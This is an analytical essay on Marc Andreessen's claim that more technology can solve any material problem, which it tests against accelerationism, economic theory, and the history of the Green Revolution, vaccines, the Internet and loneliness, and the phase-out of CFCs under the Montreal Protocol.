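# Marc Andreessen's claim that more technology can solve any material problem

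## What Andreessen wrote and how it serves accelerationism

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer turned venture capitalist. He helped write Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, co-founded Netscape, and in 2009 started the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. In October 2023 he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on the firm's website. The essay has about 5,000 words in fifteen short parts, and many of its paragraphs open with "We believe". Techno-optimism is the view that technology does much more good than harm, or that people can make it do so. Andreessen defends a strong version, stating under the heading "Technology" that there is "no material problem", whether nature or technology created it, that "cannot be solved with more technology". He never defines a material problem, but most of his examples concern physical conditions such as hunger,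 cold and disease, which is the natural sense of the phrase.

### The argument around the sentence

Andreessen's claim concludes an argument about economic growth. He holds that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that growth has only three sources: more people, more use of natural resources, and technology. He writes that rich countries are losing population and that resource use has "sharp limits, both real and political", so he concludes that only technology can be a lasting source of growth. He counts both new knowledge and new tools as technology, and he measures its progress as economists do, by how much more people can produce each year from fewer inputs.

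Andreessen's account of the sources of growth leaves out capital (machines, buildings, roads), which growth economists normally count as a separate source. The omission does little damage to his argument, because in Robert Solow's standard model of 1956 capital has diminishing returns and only technology sustains growth per person in the long run. The bigger gap is that even if only technology can keep growth going forever, it may fail to do so, and growth may still leave some material problems unsolved. Andreessen himself quotes the economist Paul Collier's remark that growth "is not a cure-all". His claim that more technology can solve any material problem therefore needs support beyond the argument about growth.

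Andreessen lists seven problems and the technological responses to them. Starvation led to the Green Revolution (the high-yield crops, fertilisers and irrigation that spread through Asia and Latin America from the 1960s), darkness to electric lighting, cold to indoor heating, heat to air conditioning, isolation to the Internet and pandemics to vaccines. For the seventh problem, poverty, he switches to the present tense, and "we invent technology to create abundance" describes work in progress. Historians may dispute how complete the other six solutions are, but the choice of examples and the wording matter more to the meaning of his claim. None of the seven is a clear case of a problem that technology caused, although the claim explicitly covers such problems. Isolation is also a doubtful example of a material problem, and Andreessen closes the list by promising to solve any "real world problem",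 without the word "material". A reader who agreed about cold and darkness is now agreeing to a much broader claim.

### Four claims in one sentence

People who argue about the sentence are often arguing about different claims. At least four are in play:

1. Possibility: for every material problem, some technology that the laws of nature allow would solve it.
2. Delivery: markets will in fact produce that technology.
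3. Sufficiency: the technology will do the job without laws, treaties or redistribution.
4. No brakes: nobody should therefore slow technology down.

Read literally, Andreessen's claim is only that a technological solution to any material problem is possible, which is very hard to refute. If a critic points to a disease that no drug cures, a defender can reply that a cure is possible but nobody has found it yet. The same reply works for any unsolved problem, so no unsolved problem can ever refute the claim. A critic would have to show that physics forbids every solution to a problem, which is rarely possible for problems anyone cares about.

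Past successes cannot prove the claim either. Seven solved problems, or seven thousand, do not show that the next one can be solved, and a list of successes is also weak evidence because it leaves out the problems nobody solved. In 1958 the philosopher John Watkins wrote about "all-and-some" statements, which have this form (for every problem there is some technology that solves it), and pointed out that observation can neither verify nor falsify them. He thought they could still guide research, because people who believe them keep looking. Andreessen quotes Thomas Edison in the same spirit at the beginning of his manifesto: "There's a way to do it better. Find it."

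The stronger claims can be tested against evidence. If a technology arrives only because a government paid for it, that counts against the claim that markets will deliver solutions. If it works only once a law compels its use, that counts against the claim that technology is enough by itself. The claim that technology should not be slowed is a recommendation, so it depends on showing that delay does more harm than it prevents. This doesn't follow from the claim that technology can solve any material problem. A regulator could fully accept that claim and still hold back a dangerous product until engineers have built a safeguard.

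It is not entirely clear how many of the four Andreessen holds. He calls free markets "the most effective way to organize a technological economy", which is close to delivery. But he also praises Project Independence, President Nixon's 1973 plan, which Andreessen says called for building 1,000 nuclear power plants. He rejects a universal basic income but sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that "protects the vulnerable", so he does not hold sufficiency in its pure form.

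### Simon and Deutsch, Weinberg and Hardin

Andreessen credits two writers who argued for parts of this at length. In his 1981 book *The Ultimate Resource*, the economist Julian Simon argued that solutions do arrive. A shortage raises the price of a material, which sends people looking for new deposits, thriftier methods and substitutes. What they find usually leaves everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened. The ultimate resource is therefore human ingenuity, and more people means more of it. In 1980 Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would get cheaper over ten years after inflation, and all five did, though he would have lost over many other ten-year stretches of the twentieth century. Simon's argument has two conditions that Andreessen's sentence lacks. Simon expected solutions in a free society, which assumes a good deal about institutions. People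 must also pay for what they use up, and a factory that pollutes air nobody owns has no price to push it to stop.

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. He reasoned that if people could never bring about some physical change, however much they knew, that permanent failure would itself be a regularity of nature, and therefore a law. This may stretch the word "law" too far, since it would cover any failure that lasts. Even if the argument is right, it does not establish when a problem will be solved. Although Deutsch held that problems are soluble, he did not claim that people will solve each one before it does its damage, and he criticised blind optimism, which proceeds as if the bad outcome were known not to happen. He also counted moral and political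 knowledge among the knowledge people need, so his principle does not support the idea that devices are enough. Andreessen quotes him near the end of the manifesto, on the "duty to be optimistic".

Doubts that technology is sufficient are older than either book. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, popularised the phrase "technological fix" in 1966 and favoured such fixes. He argued that persuading millions of people to change their behaviour is slow and uncertain, so it is often easier to give them a device that makes the old behaviour harmless. Building safer cars, for instance, is easier than reforming drivers. But Weinberg conceded that fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. His own example was the hydrogen bomb, which he credited with keeping an unstable peace. He concluded that technology would never replace social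 engineering, though it could give it more time to work.

Two years later the biologist Garrett Hardin went further in "The Tragedy of the Commons", an essay in *Science*. He defined a technical solution as one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences and little or none in human values, and argued that some problems have "no technical solution". His example is a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but suffers only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing, so each herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Better grass would only postpone the failure. Hardin's remedy was coercion that the people affected agree to.

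Garrett Hardin's main case in "The Tragedy of the Commons" was population growth, and it has aged badly, because birth rates fell in most of the world without the coercion he wanted. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented many communities that had kept a commons in good order under their own rules. Hardin's pasture model survives her findings because it describes a commons without rules. Andreessen's best answer would be that an invention can change the incentives, as barbed wire did from the 1870s by making it cheap to fence the American plains. This is a good answer, but it also shows the limit of his claim about technology, since a fence protects a pasture only where a court will recognise who owns the land.

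### From the sentence to accelerationism

Andreessen moves quickly from arguing that technology solves problems to arguing that it should advance faster. He claims that entrepreneurs learn from prices what people need. He then joins markets to technology and calls the result the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the British philosopher Nick Land. Falling prices free up spending power, the spending creates new demand, entrepreneurs invent things to meet it, and prices fall again, in a spiral that he says "never ends". Andreessen then endorses accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". His stated purpose is to ensure that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", on which each advance speeds up the next, comes true. But if acceleration is a law and the spiral never ends, neither should need deliberate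 propulsion.

In his older version of accelerationism, Land wanted to intensify capitalism to transform society, with no assurance that humans would like the outcome. Andreessen promises that the machine "works for us". His version is closer to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose supporters want technology, above all AI, developed fast and with few restrictions. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members see AI as a possible threat to human survival. The earliest known trace of e/acc is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors. One of them, @BasedBeffJezos, was identified in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former quantum computing engineer at Google. The founders also argue that life exists to spread and use ever more energy. Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his social media profile before the manifesto came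 out, and he ends the manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints" that includes Land, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, who also co-wrote the newsletter.

For accelerationists, the most useful part of Andreessen's sentence is its mention of problems that technology created, because it lets them treat the harm a technology does as a reason to build more technology. Critics call this techno-solutionism, which *The belief in Moore's Law is undermining ICT climate action* (2024) defines to include belief in technological solutions "even where the problem has originated from our over-reliance on technology itself". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) instead identifies e/acc's "blind faith in markets" to guide technology as its most worrying feature, more than its faith in technology. On that view, the weak point in Andreessen's claim is whether markets will deliver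 the solutions.

Andreessen then lists the manifesto's enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has run for six decades under names such as "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of a disaster with no recovery), "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "risk management" and the "Precautionary Principle". A common version of that principle holds that people should not wait for full scientific certainty before guarding against serious harm. Andreessen calls it "deeply immoral" and writes that people invented it to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians more often trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s. He also writes that techno-optimism is "not a political philosophy", though Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as, more than anything else, "a political-economic tract".

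Nothing on Andreessen's list of enemies conflicts with the claim that a technical solution to every material problem is possible. A risk manager can believe that every hazard has a technical remedy and spend a career looking for those remedies. Risk management is an enemy only if the remedies will arrive and work without it, or if any slowing does more harm than good. Andreessen needs one of these two claims, and his sentence, on the reading that is hardest to refute, supports neither. He argues separately that slowing AI causes deaths, but the sentence doesn't support that argument.

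Many people in the industry praised the manifesto, including Tobias Lütke of Shopify, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the investor Steven Sinofsky. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 per cent of its roughly 108 statements but disagreed with Andreessen about existential risk from AI. In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) counted the economists Noah Smith, Robin Hanson and Joshua Gans among the more positive respondents and the columnist Ezra Klein among the more negative. These supporters praised the manifesto as a whole. The sentence about material problems appears on its own in the work of scholars and of critics, such as OnlySky's *The blind, dangerous enthusiasm of a ‘Techno-Optimist’*.

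### What two discourse studies found in 2025

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to measure excessive trust in technology among the people who run and fund AI. Pérez-Urbina started with 19 executives and investors, including Andreessen because his venture firm, a16z, is large and has invested in a leading AI company. Pérez-Urbina gathered 32 of their essays, opinion pieces and book chapters published since 2017, and kept two texts each from the seven people who had written most. Andreessen's were the manifesto and "Why AI Will Save the World", from June 2023. Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences, for instance as treating technology as the engine of progress or as dismissing a concern, and weighted the counts per 1,000 words. A text's adherence score is its total for the doctrine minus its total against. Its balance score is the smaller total divided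 by the sum of both, so 0 means the text is wholly one-sided and 0.5 means it is even.

The texts leaned moderately towards the doctrine on average, but varied widely. Both of Andreessen's were extreme and one-sided, and the manifesto contained more dismissal of concerns than any other text in the set. In the other 13 texts, wherever authors admitted a risk, they went on to manage it, justify it or resolve it in technology's favour. Pérez-Urbina says the manifesto, by contrast, acknowledges no concerns at all. That is slightly too strong, since Andreessen concedes it is "undoubtedly true" that machines take some choices out of people's lives, before saying that abundance more than makes up for it. The method is also somewhat circular, because Pérez-Urbina prints Andreessen's sentence directly above the definition of the doctrine, so the manifesto could be expected to fit. Proposing a technical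 remedy for a risk raises the adherence score whether or not the remedy would work, so the scores are evidence about rhetoric, not about whether the claim is true.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts, one from each camp in the argument over AI risk. Andreessen's manifesto represents accelerationism. The other two are a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text describes, whose values it favours, what part it gives to science and how much room it leaves for human choice. Their main finding is that all three treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the camp's own remedy. They argue that Andreessen rejects technological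 determinism in theory but replaces it with market determinism. The manifesto supports this reading, since it describes an endless spiral that still needs a push. Their reading of his claim about material problems as "equating technology with the good" is less convincing, because he acknowledges in the same sentence that technology creates problems. The study also relies on a single essay to represent accelerationism, which is a small sample of a movement.

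### Andreessen and US policy by late 2026

Andreessen has since become bolder about AI and much more involved in politics. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, and the same month they backed Donald Trump for president. They said on their podcast that they had discussed Trump's AI platform with him over dinner, including his promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. In 2026 Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI had reached artificial general intelligence, or human-level ability in all areas, "about 3 months ago", according to *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (Hale, 2026), published in June.

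It is harder to establish how far accelerationists have shaped US policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev see accelerationist rhetoric in Trump's 2025 order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", but say they cannot explain how such ideas reach policymakers. In September 2026 Trump refused the slowdown that the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributed the refusal to rivalry with China, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, quoted Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This argument for speed does not depend on technology solving every material problem. The administration has also restricted AI companies. Mike Masnick, a severe critic of Andreessen, pointed out in Techdirt in June 2026 that within a few weeks it had made Anthropic switch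 off two models and OpenAI limit the release of a third, with no protest from Andreessen or Horowitz. By October Trump had set up a "super intelligence" task force, which Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described as having to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

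## The problems he says technology solved: hunger, pandemics and isolation

Andreessen's seven examples can't prove that technology will solve every material problem, but they are historical claims that readers can check. The Green Revolution and vaccines did much of what he credits them with, though he leaves out the considerable help they had from governments and charities. The Internet is a much weaker example of technology solving a problem.

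### Hunger

The Green Revolution began with shorter plants. Traditional wheat and rice grow tall and tend to topple over before harvest when heavily fertilised. From the mid-1950s breeders in Mexico, and soon afterwards in the Philippines, produced varieties with short, stiff straw that could hold up a heavy head of grain. These plants also put more of their energy into grain and less into stalks and leaves. Fertiliser now raised yields more than it ever had, provided the crop got enough water, so harvests rose fastest on irrigated land in Asia. Much of Africa depended on rain and on crops such as cassava, sorghum and millet, and gained little for decades.

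Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimated how this affected incomes in 90 developing countries. A country with improving farms might have been getting richer anyway, so they used the release dates of new crop varieties, which no single country chose. International research centres released high-yielding wheat and rice to the developing world in 1965 and maize soon after, but had little to offer for barley, sorghum or millet until the 1980s. Within each country and year, the economists compared yields of crops that already had new varieties with yields of crops that did not. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affects every crop alike, such as a drought or a tractor subsidy.

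They then worked out how much each country stood to gain from its old mix of crops:

GR = Σ (aₖ × sₖ)

Here aₖ is the factor by which the new varieties multiplied the yield of crop k, and sₖ is that crop's share of the country's production before the Green Revolution. Suppose a country grew half rice and half cassava, and its rice yields rose by 60 per cent while its cassava yields stayed the same. Its score is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.3, a gain of 30 per cent. The last step was to test whether countries with higher scores became richer.

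The new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010, and farmers gained more by moving land and labour to the improved crops. A ten-year delay would have left income per head in 2010 about 17 per cent lower. Without the Green Revolution, it might have been half what it was, though Gollin and colleagues stress how uncertain that figure is. They also found that fertility fell, so the extra food did not simply feed a larger population. A ten-year delay would have meant over 200 million more people.

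The estimate for yields is more reliable than the one for income. Many of the countries with the most to gain from the seeds were in Asia, and if Asian economies had other reasons to grow quickly after 1965, the income estimate may include some growth that the seeds didn't cause. Even a much smaller effect would put the Green Revolution among the most valuable inventions of the century, so it is a good example for Andreessen to use.

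But the seeds came from research centres funded by the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations and several national aid agencies, not from markets. The funders acted partly out of humanitarian concern and partly because Western governments feared rural revolutions during the Cold War. The centres gave their varieties away. A company would have struggled to make money from them, because a farmer who has bought such seed once can grow next year's supply and share it with neighbours. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". Economists more often conclude that firms will invest too little in inventions that mostly benefit other people, and the history of these seeds fits that conclusion better.

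Hunger has fallen a long way since then. The UN estimates that roughly a third of people in developing countries were undernourished around 1970. UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026) reports that 645 million people, or 7.8 per cent of the world's population, were hungry in 2025. The two estimates differ in method and coverage, but not by enough to explain the drop. Africa now has more hungry people than Asia for the first time, at 309 million. About 2 billion more people get enough calories but cannot afford a healthy diet. Better seeds can help them only so much, because processing, transport and wholesaling make up 70 to 75 per cent of what shoppers pay.

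Famine has returned as well. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies and charities, confirms a famine only when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of children are acutely malnourished, and two people in every 10,000 die each day of hunger or of hunger and disease together. In August 2024 the IPC's review committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for more than 400,000 displaced people in Sudan. The finding was its first in over seven years. WFP's *Famine confirmed in Sudan’s North Darfur, confirming UN agencies worst fears* (2024) attributes the famine to war, displacement and restrictions on aid. The IPC confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate a year later, and in the Sudanese towns of El Fasher and Kadugli in November 2025.

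WHO's *Famine confirmed for first time in Gaza* (2025) reports that the war had damaged or cut off about 98 per cent of Gaza's cropland and that severe restrictions kept out aid. In *Remarks on Gaza at the UN press briefing and Q&A*, the UN's relief chief, Fletcher (2025), called it a famine "within a few hundred metres of food" and accused Israel of systematic obstruction. The Israeli government denied both the famine and the obstruction. A ceasefire began on 10 October and more aid got in. Inayatullah's *Famine over in Gaza, situation still 'critical'* (2025) reports that by December the IPC no longer classified any part of Gaza as in famine. Hunger also eased in parts of Sudan. IPC's *Sudan* (2025) counts 3.4 million fewer acutely hungry people than in the previous analysis, mainly because fighting had eased and aid had got through in Khartoum and two other states. Hunger deepened in most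 of Darfur and Kordofan.

The economist Amartya Sen explained in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) how people can starve even when there is food nearby. He used the term "entitlement" for all the food a person can grow, buy, earn or receive from others. Someone whose entitlement collapses will starve even if the food supply holds up. His main case was the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. By his figures, the food supply that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice faster than the wages of farm labourers. Critics dispute his harvest figures, and a bigger shortfall would weaken the Bengal case, though not the general argument. Sen also admitted that his approach deals with legal ways of getting food and handles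 looting badly. It has similar trouble with sieges such as the one in El Fasher, where armed men mattered more than prices.

The supply of food still matters. IPC's *SUDAN* (2026), an alert from October, describes severe drought and failed crops across more than half the country, and hardier seeds or better irrigation could help there. But armed conflict drives hunger in 12 of the world's 16 worst hotspots, according to a UN assessment reported in November by Schoenthaler (2026) in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*. Aid to the five countries in most danger fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2025. Andreessen could fairly answer that a siege is a political problem and so lies outside his claim, but that would also exclude most recent famines from the problem of starvation that he says the Green Revolution solved.

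### Pandemics

Vaccination has eradicated one human disease, smallpox. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, ten years after the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign. Freeze-dried vaccine and a better needle helped a great deal in the final decades. But people kept dying of smallpox for most of the 181 years between Jenner's test and the last natural case, even though a working vaccine existed.

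COVID-19 vaccines came within a year, and researchers agree that they saved many lives but not on how many. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated 19.8 million in 185 countries between December 2020 and December 2021. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, estimated only 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million, even though their estimate covers almost four years.

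Watson's team fitted a model of each country's epidemic to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, then simulated the epidemic with and without vaccines. In the run without vaccines, the virus spreads further and hospitals fill up. Ioannidis's team multiplied estimates of how many people of each age caught the virus by the share of infected people who die, without simulating an epidemic. They assumed that vaccines prevented 75 per cent of those deaths before the Omicron variant and 50 per cent afterwards.

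Slower spread and less crowded hospitals account for only 4.3 million of Watson's 19.8 million, so most of the gap must come from estimates of how many unvaccinated people would have caught the virus and how many of those would have died. Ioannidis has long argued for lower fatality rates than most epidemiologists accept. Watson's model errs in the other direction, because it assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same with no vaccine and far more deaths around them, when in reality many people would have stayed at home. The true number probably lies between the two estimates, and even the lowest figure in the range is 1.4 million lives saved, so Andreessen is right that the technology worked.

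He is less right about who delivered it. Hussain Lalani and colleagues calculated in a 2023 *BMJ* study that the US government had put $31.9 billion into the mRNA vaccines, including $29.2 billion to buy doses. Pfizer took no American money for development, but it had a large advance order, and its partner BioNTech had a German grant. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in The Elysian's *Yes, I am a techno-optimist*, calls this kind of support "certainly statist", though a long way from Soviet planning. Private companies did invent, test and manufacture the vaccines at remarkable speed, but they had a guaranteed buyer.

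Many people also went unvaccinated after vaccines were developed. At the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. Watson's team estimated that meeting the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of people in every country by then would have saved about 600,000 more lives. In the United States, supply was no longer the problem by mid-2021, but KFF, an American health research group, estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 deaths among unvaccinated adults between June 2021 and March 2022. Some technology, such as vaccines that need no refrigeration or injection, could help with both failures, but distrust is harder to solve this way.

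### Isolation

In Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias accuses Andreessen of sneaking the Internet onto a list of more useful inventions. Yglesias writes that the other five routinely save lives, while he had used the Internet the night before to waste an hour on a video about meatball sandwiches. He objects that people have not become less isolated since the Internet was built, and that nobody built it to end isolation. Most of the people behind ARPANET, its American military predecessor, say they wanted to share scarce supercomputers, and a few mention nuclear war.

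The first objection is historically accurate but barely weakens Andreessen's claim, because an invention can solve a problem its makers never thought about. The second is serious. The World Health Organization's commission on social connection reported in June 2025 that about one person in six is lonely, and linked loneliness to about 871,000 deaths a year. Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants, while isolation is a lack of contact, which the commission estimated affects up to a third of older adults and a quarter of adolescents. These figures don't show that the Internet made things worse. The commission found loneliness more common in poor countries (about 24 per cent) than in rich ones (about 11 per cent), where far more people are online. Yglesias himself thinks the media exaggerate the evidence of a rise.

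Experiments give a better idea of what the technology can do. Sara Czaja and colleagues (2018) recruited 300 Americans aged 65 or over who lived alone. Half received a simplified computer with email, Internet access and local information, and the other half received a binder of similar material. After six months, the computer group was less lonely and felt better supported than the binder group. After a year, the groups no longer differed, though the computer users were still better off than when they started.

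Chatbots are new in that they provide company themselves, rather than only connecting people to each other. In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or in one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. On average, participants used it for only about five minutes a day. They ended slightly less lonely on average but also spent slightly less time with other people. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The trial can't show whether heavier use caused these differences, because participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average improvement in loneliness might have happened anyway.

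The Internet has almost completely solved the isolation caused by distance. A migrant worker can now see and speak to family on another continent for next to nothing, which would have cost a day's wages in 1990. Andreessen has a good case on this kind of isolation, but the evidence so far shows modest and temporary help for people who have nobody to call.

### Distribution and planning

Adam Lee, writing in OnlySky, objects that most of the world's problems persist because people do not share fairly what they already have. "The existence of poverty is a choice", he writes, and rich countries could end it with taxes and redistribution. The arithmetic supports him on extreme poverty. About 800 million people live below the World Bank's line of $3 a day. If each of them were a full dollar a day short, the gap would be around $290 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of world output. Finding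 those people and getting money to them would cost more, but not enough to change that conclusion.

The best reply is that somebody has to produce a surplus before anyone can share it. The Maddison Project estimates that the world produced roughly $3 per person per day in modern prices around 1820, so dividing it equally would have left almost everybody poor. Growth has also done more than transfers to reduce poverty since then. Close to 800 million people in China have left extreme poverty over the past four decades, mainly because productivity rose. Andreessen adds that markets create the wealth that pays for welfare. The Elysian answers that this wealth pays for welfare only because governments tax it and pass it on. Growth made Lee's remedy affordable, but governments still have to carry it out. Neither more growth nor fairer taxes would have got food into El Fasher.

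Lee's other, cleverer objection is that Andreessen makes an exception for central planning. Andreessen holds that technology can solve any material problem, and calls AI a "universal problem solver", yet insists that central planning must always fail because an economy is too complex. Lee asks why planning should be the one problem that technology cannot solve. The Polish economist Oskar Lange had raised the same doubt earlier. In an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, he wrote that a computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second.

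Friedrich Hayek had anticipated the point in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the source of the "Knowledge Problem" that Andreessen invokes. Hayek argued that a planner's difficulty is getting the necessary facts, not calculating with them. Those facts are scattered among millions of people, such as the shipper who knows of a half-empty boat. Many are never written down, and some don't exist until people have to choose at a given price, so a faster computer would not have them to process. Results from China's farms support Hayek's argument. The economist Justin Lin (1992) attributed about half the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984 to the switch from collective to household farming.

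Sensors and purchase records now capture much of what only Hayek's shipper used to know, so the argument is weaker than it was in 1945, though large firms that plan with such data still rely on prices set outside them. If the argument still holds, Andreessen avoids Lee's contradiction, but only by conceding that better institutions, not better tools, remove some obstacles to feeding people. He could say that markets are themselves a technology, and he does call them a "discovery machine". But if a market counts as technology, so do a court, a treaty and a safety regulator, and he could no longer cite the power of technology as a reason to do without them.

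## Problems caused by technology: refrigerants, the ozone layer and the climate

Andreessen's claim also covers problems that technology created, including some caused by air conditioning, which he lists as the solution to heat. Air conditioning has saved many lives. Alan Barreca and colleagues (2016) found that deaths from a very hot day in the United States fell by about 75 per cent during the twentieth century, and that home air conditioning explains almost all of the fall. But the gases that made cooling cheap and safe damaged the ozone layer, and some of their replacements are powerful greenhouse gases.

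### From poisonous refrigerators to the ozone hole

A refrigerator moves heat by letting a liquid evaporate in one place, which absorbs heat, and compressing the vapour back into a liquid in another, which releases it. The liquid has to boil at a low temperature, and in the 1920s most of the practical choices were dangerous. Ammonia and sulphur dioxide are poisonous, and methyl chloride is both poisonous and flammable. Methyl chloride leaking from refrigerators killed several people in Chicago in 1928 and 1929. Thomas Midgley, who worked for General Motors, the owner of Frigidaire, looked for something safer and settled on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. At a chemists' meeting in 1930 he inhaled a lungful of one and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

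CFCs later spread to spray cans, foams and the cleaning of electronics. They are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing, but for the same reason they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen to them there. Ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which then attacks ozone (O₃):

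Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted so large a loss there, because nobody had realised how much icy clouds in the polar stratosphere speed up the destruction. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* calculates that instruments as good as today's satellites could have detected damage to the ozone layer decades earlier, by the late 1950s, when the main cause was an older solvent, carbon tetrachloride.

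### Whether substitutes or the treaty ended CFCs

Some users gave up CFCs without an international limit. After Molina and Rowland's warning, many Americans stopped buying CFC spray cans, which was easy because pumps and other propellants were cheap. The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. But the use of CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production was back to roughly its 1974 level.

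DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, started researching substitutes in the 1970s and stopped around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. The substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would have gained much by paying extra to protect an ozone layer that everyone shares. In 1986 the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

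Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and the treaty's preamble refers to "precautionary measures", so the treaty applied the kind of principle that Andreessen calls deeply immoral. The proof came within months. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and governments tightened the treaty until rich countries had to end production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a fund to help developing countries pay.

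Substitutes for CFCs also mattered, because few governments would have given up refrigeration. The first target was only a 50 per cent cut because nobody knew how much more was practical. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the political scientist Edward Parson argued that the treaty set off a race among companies to replace CFCs, and that their progress then persuaded governments to go further. Some of the solutions were very simple. Electronics makers that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs switched to water and detergent, or to soldering that needs no cleaning.

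It is hard to believe that the whole industry would have abandoned CFCs without a ban, because some companies went back to them in spite of one. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Some foam makers there had returned to CFC-11 because it was cheaper, although substitutes had been on sale for two decades. Emissions dropped again after the authorities cracked down. This is better evidence of what companies would have done without a ban than a simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues (2009), in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year and two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. People would surely have reacted long before then.

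### Recovery, and the trouble with the replacements

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), citing the last full scientific assessment, from 2022, expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

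The ozone hole varies so much with the weather that a single year is a poor measure of progress. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NOAA (2026), reported in November that an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica had made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Even so, the 2026 hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

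The recovery also faces new threats. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, because negotiators expected this use to shrink and only about 0.5 per cent to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which found that the use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes, enough to delay recovery by roughly seven years. Rockets also damage the ozone layer. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* estimates that 2,040 launches a year would thin the layer by 0.29 per cent in 2030. The layer is still about 2 per cent thinner than it was before CFCs.

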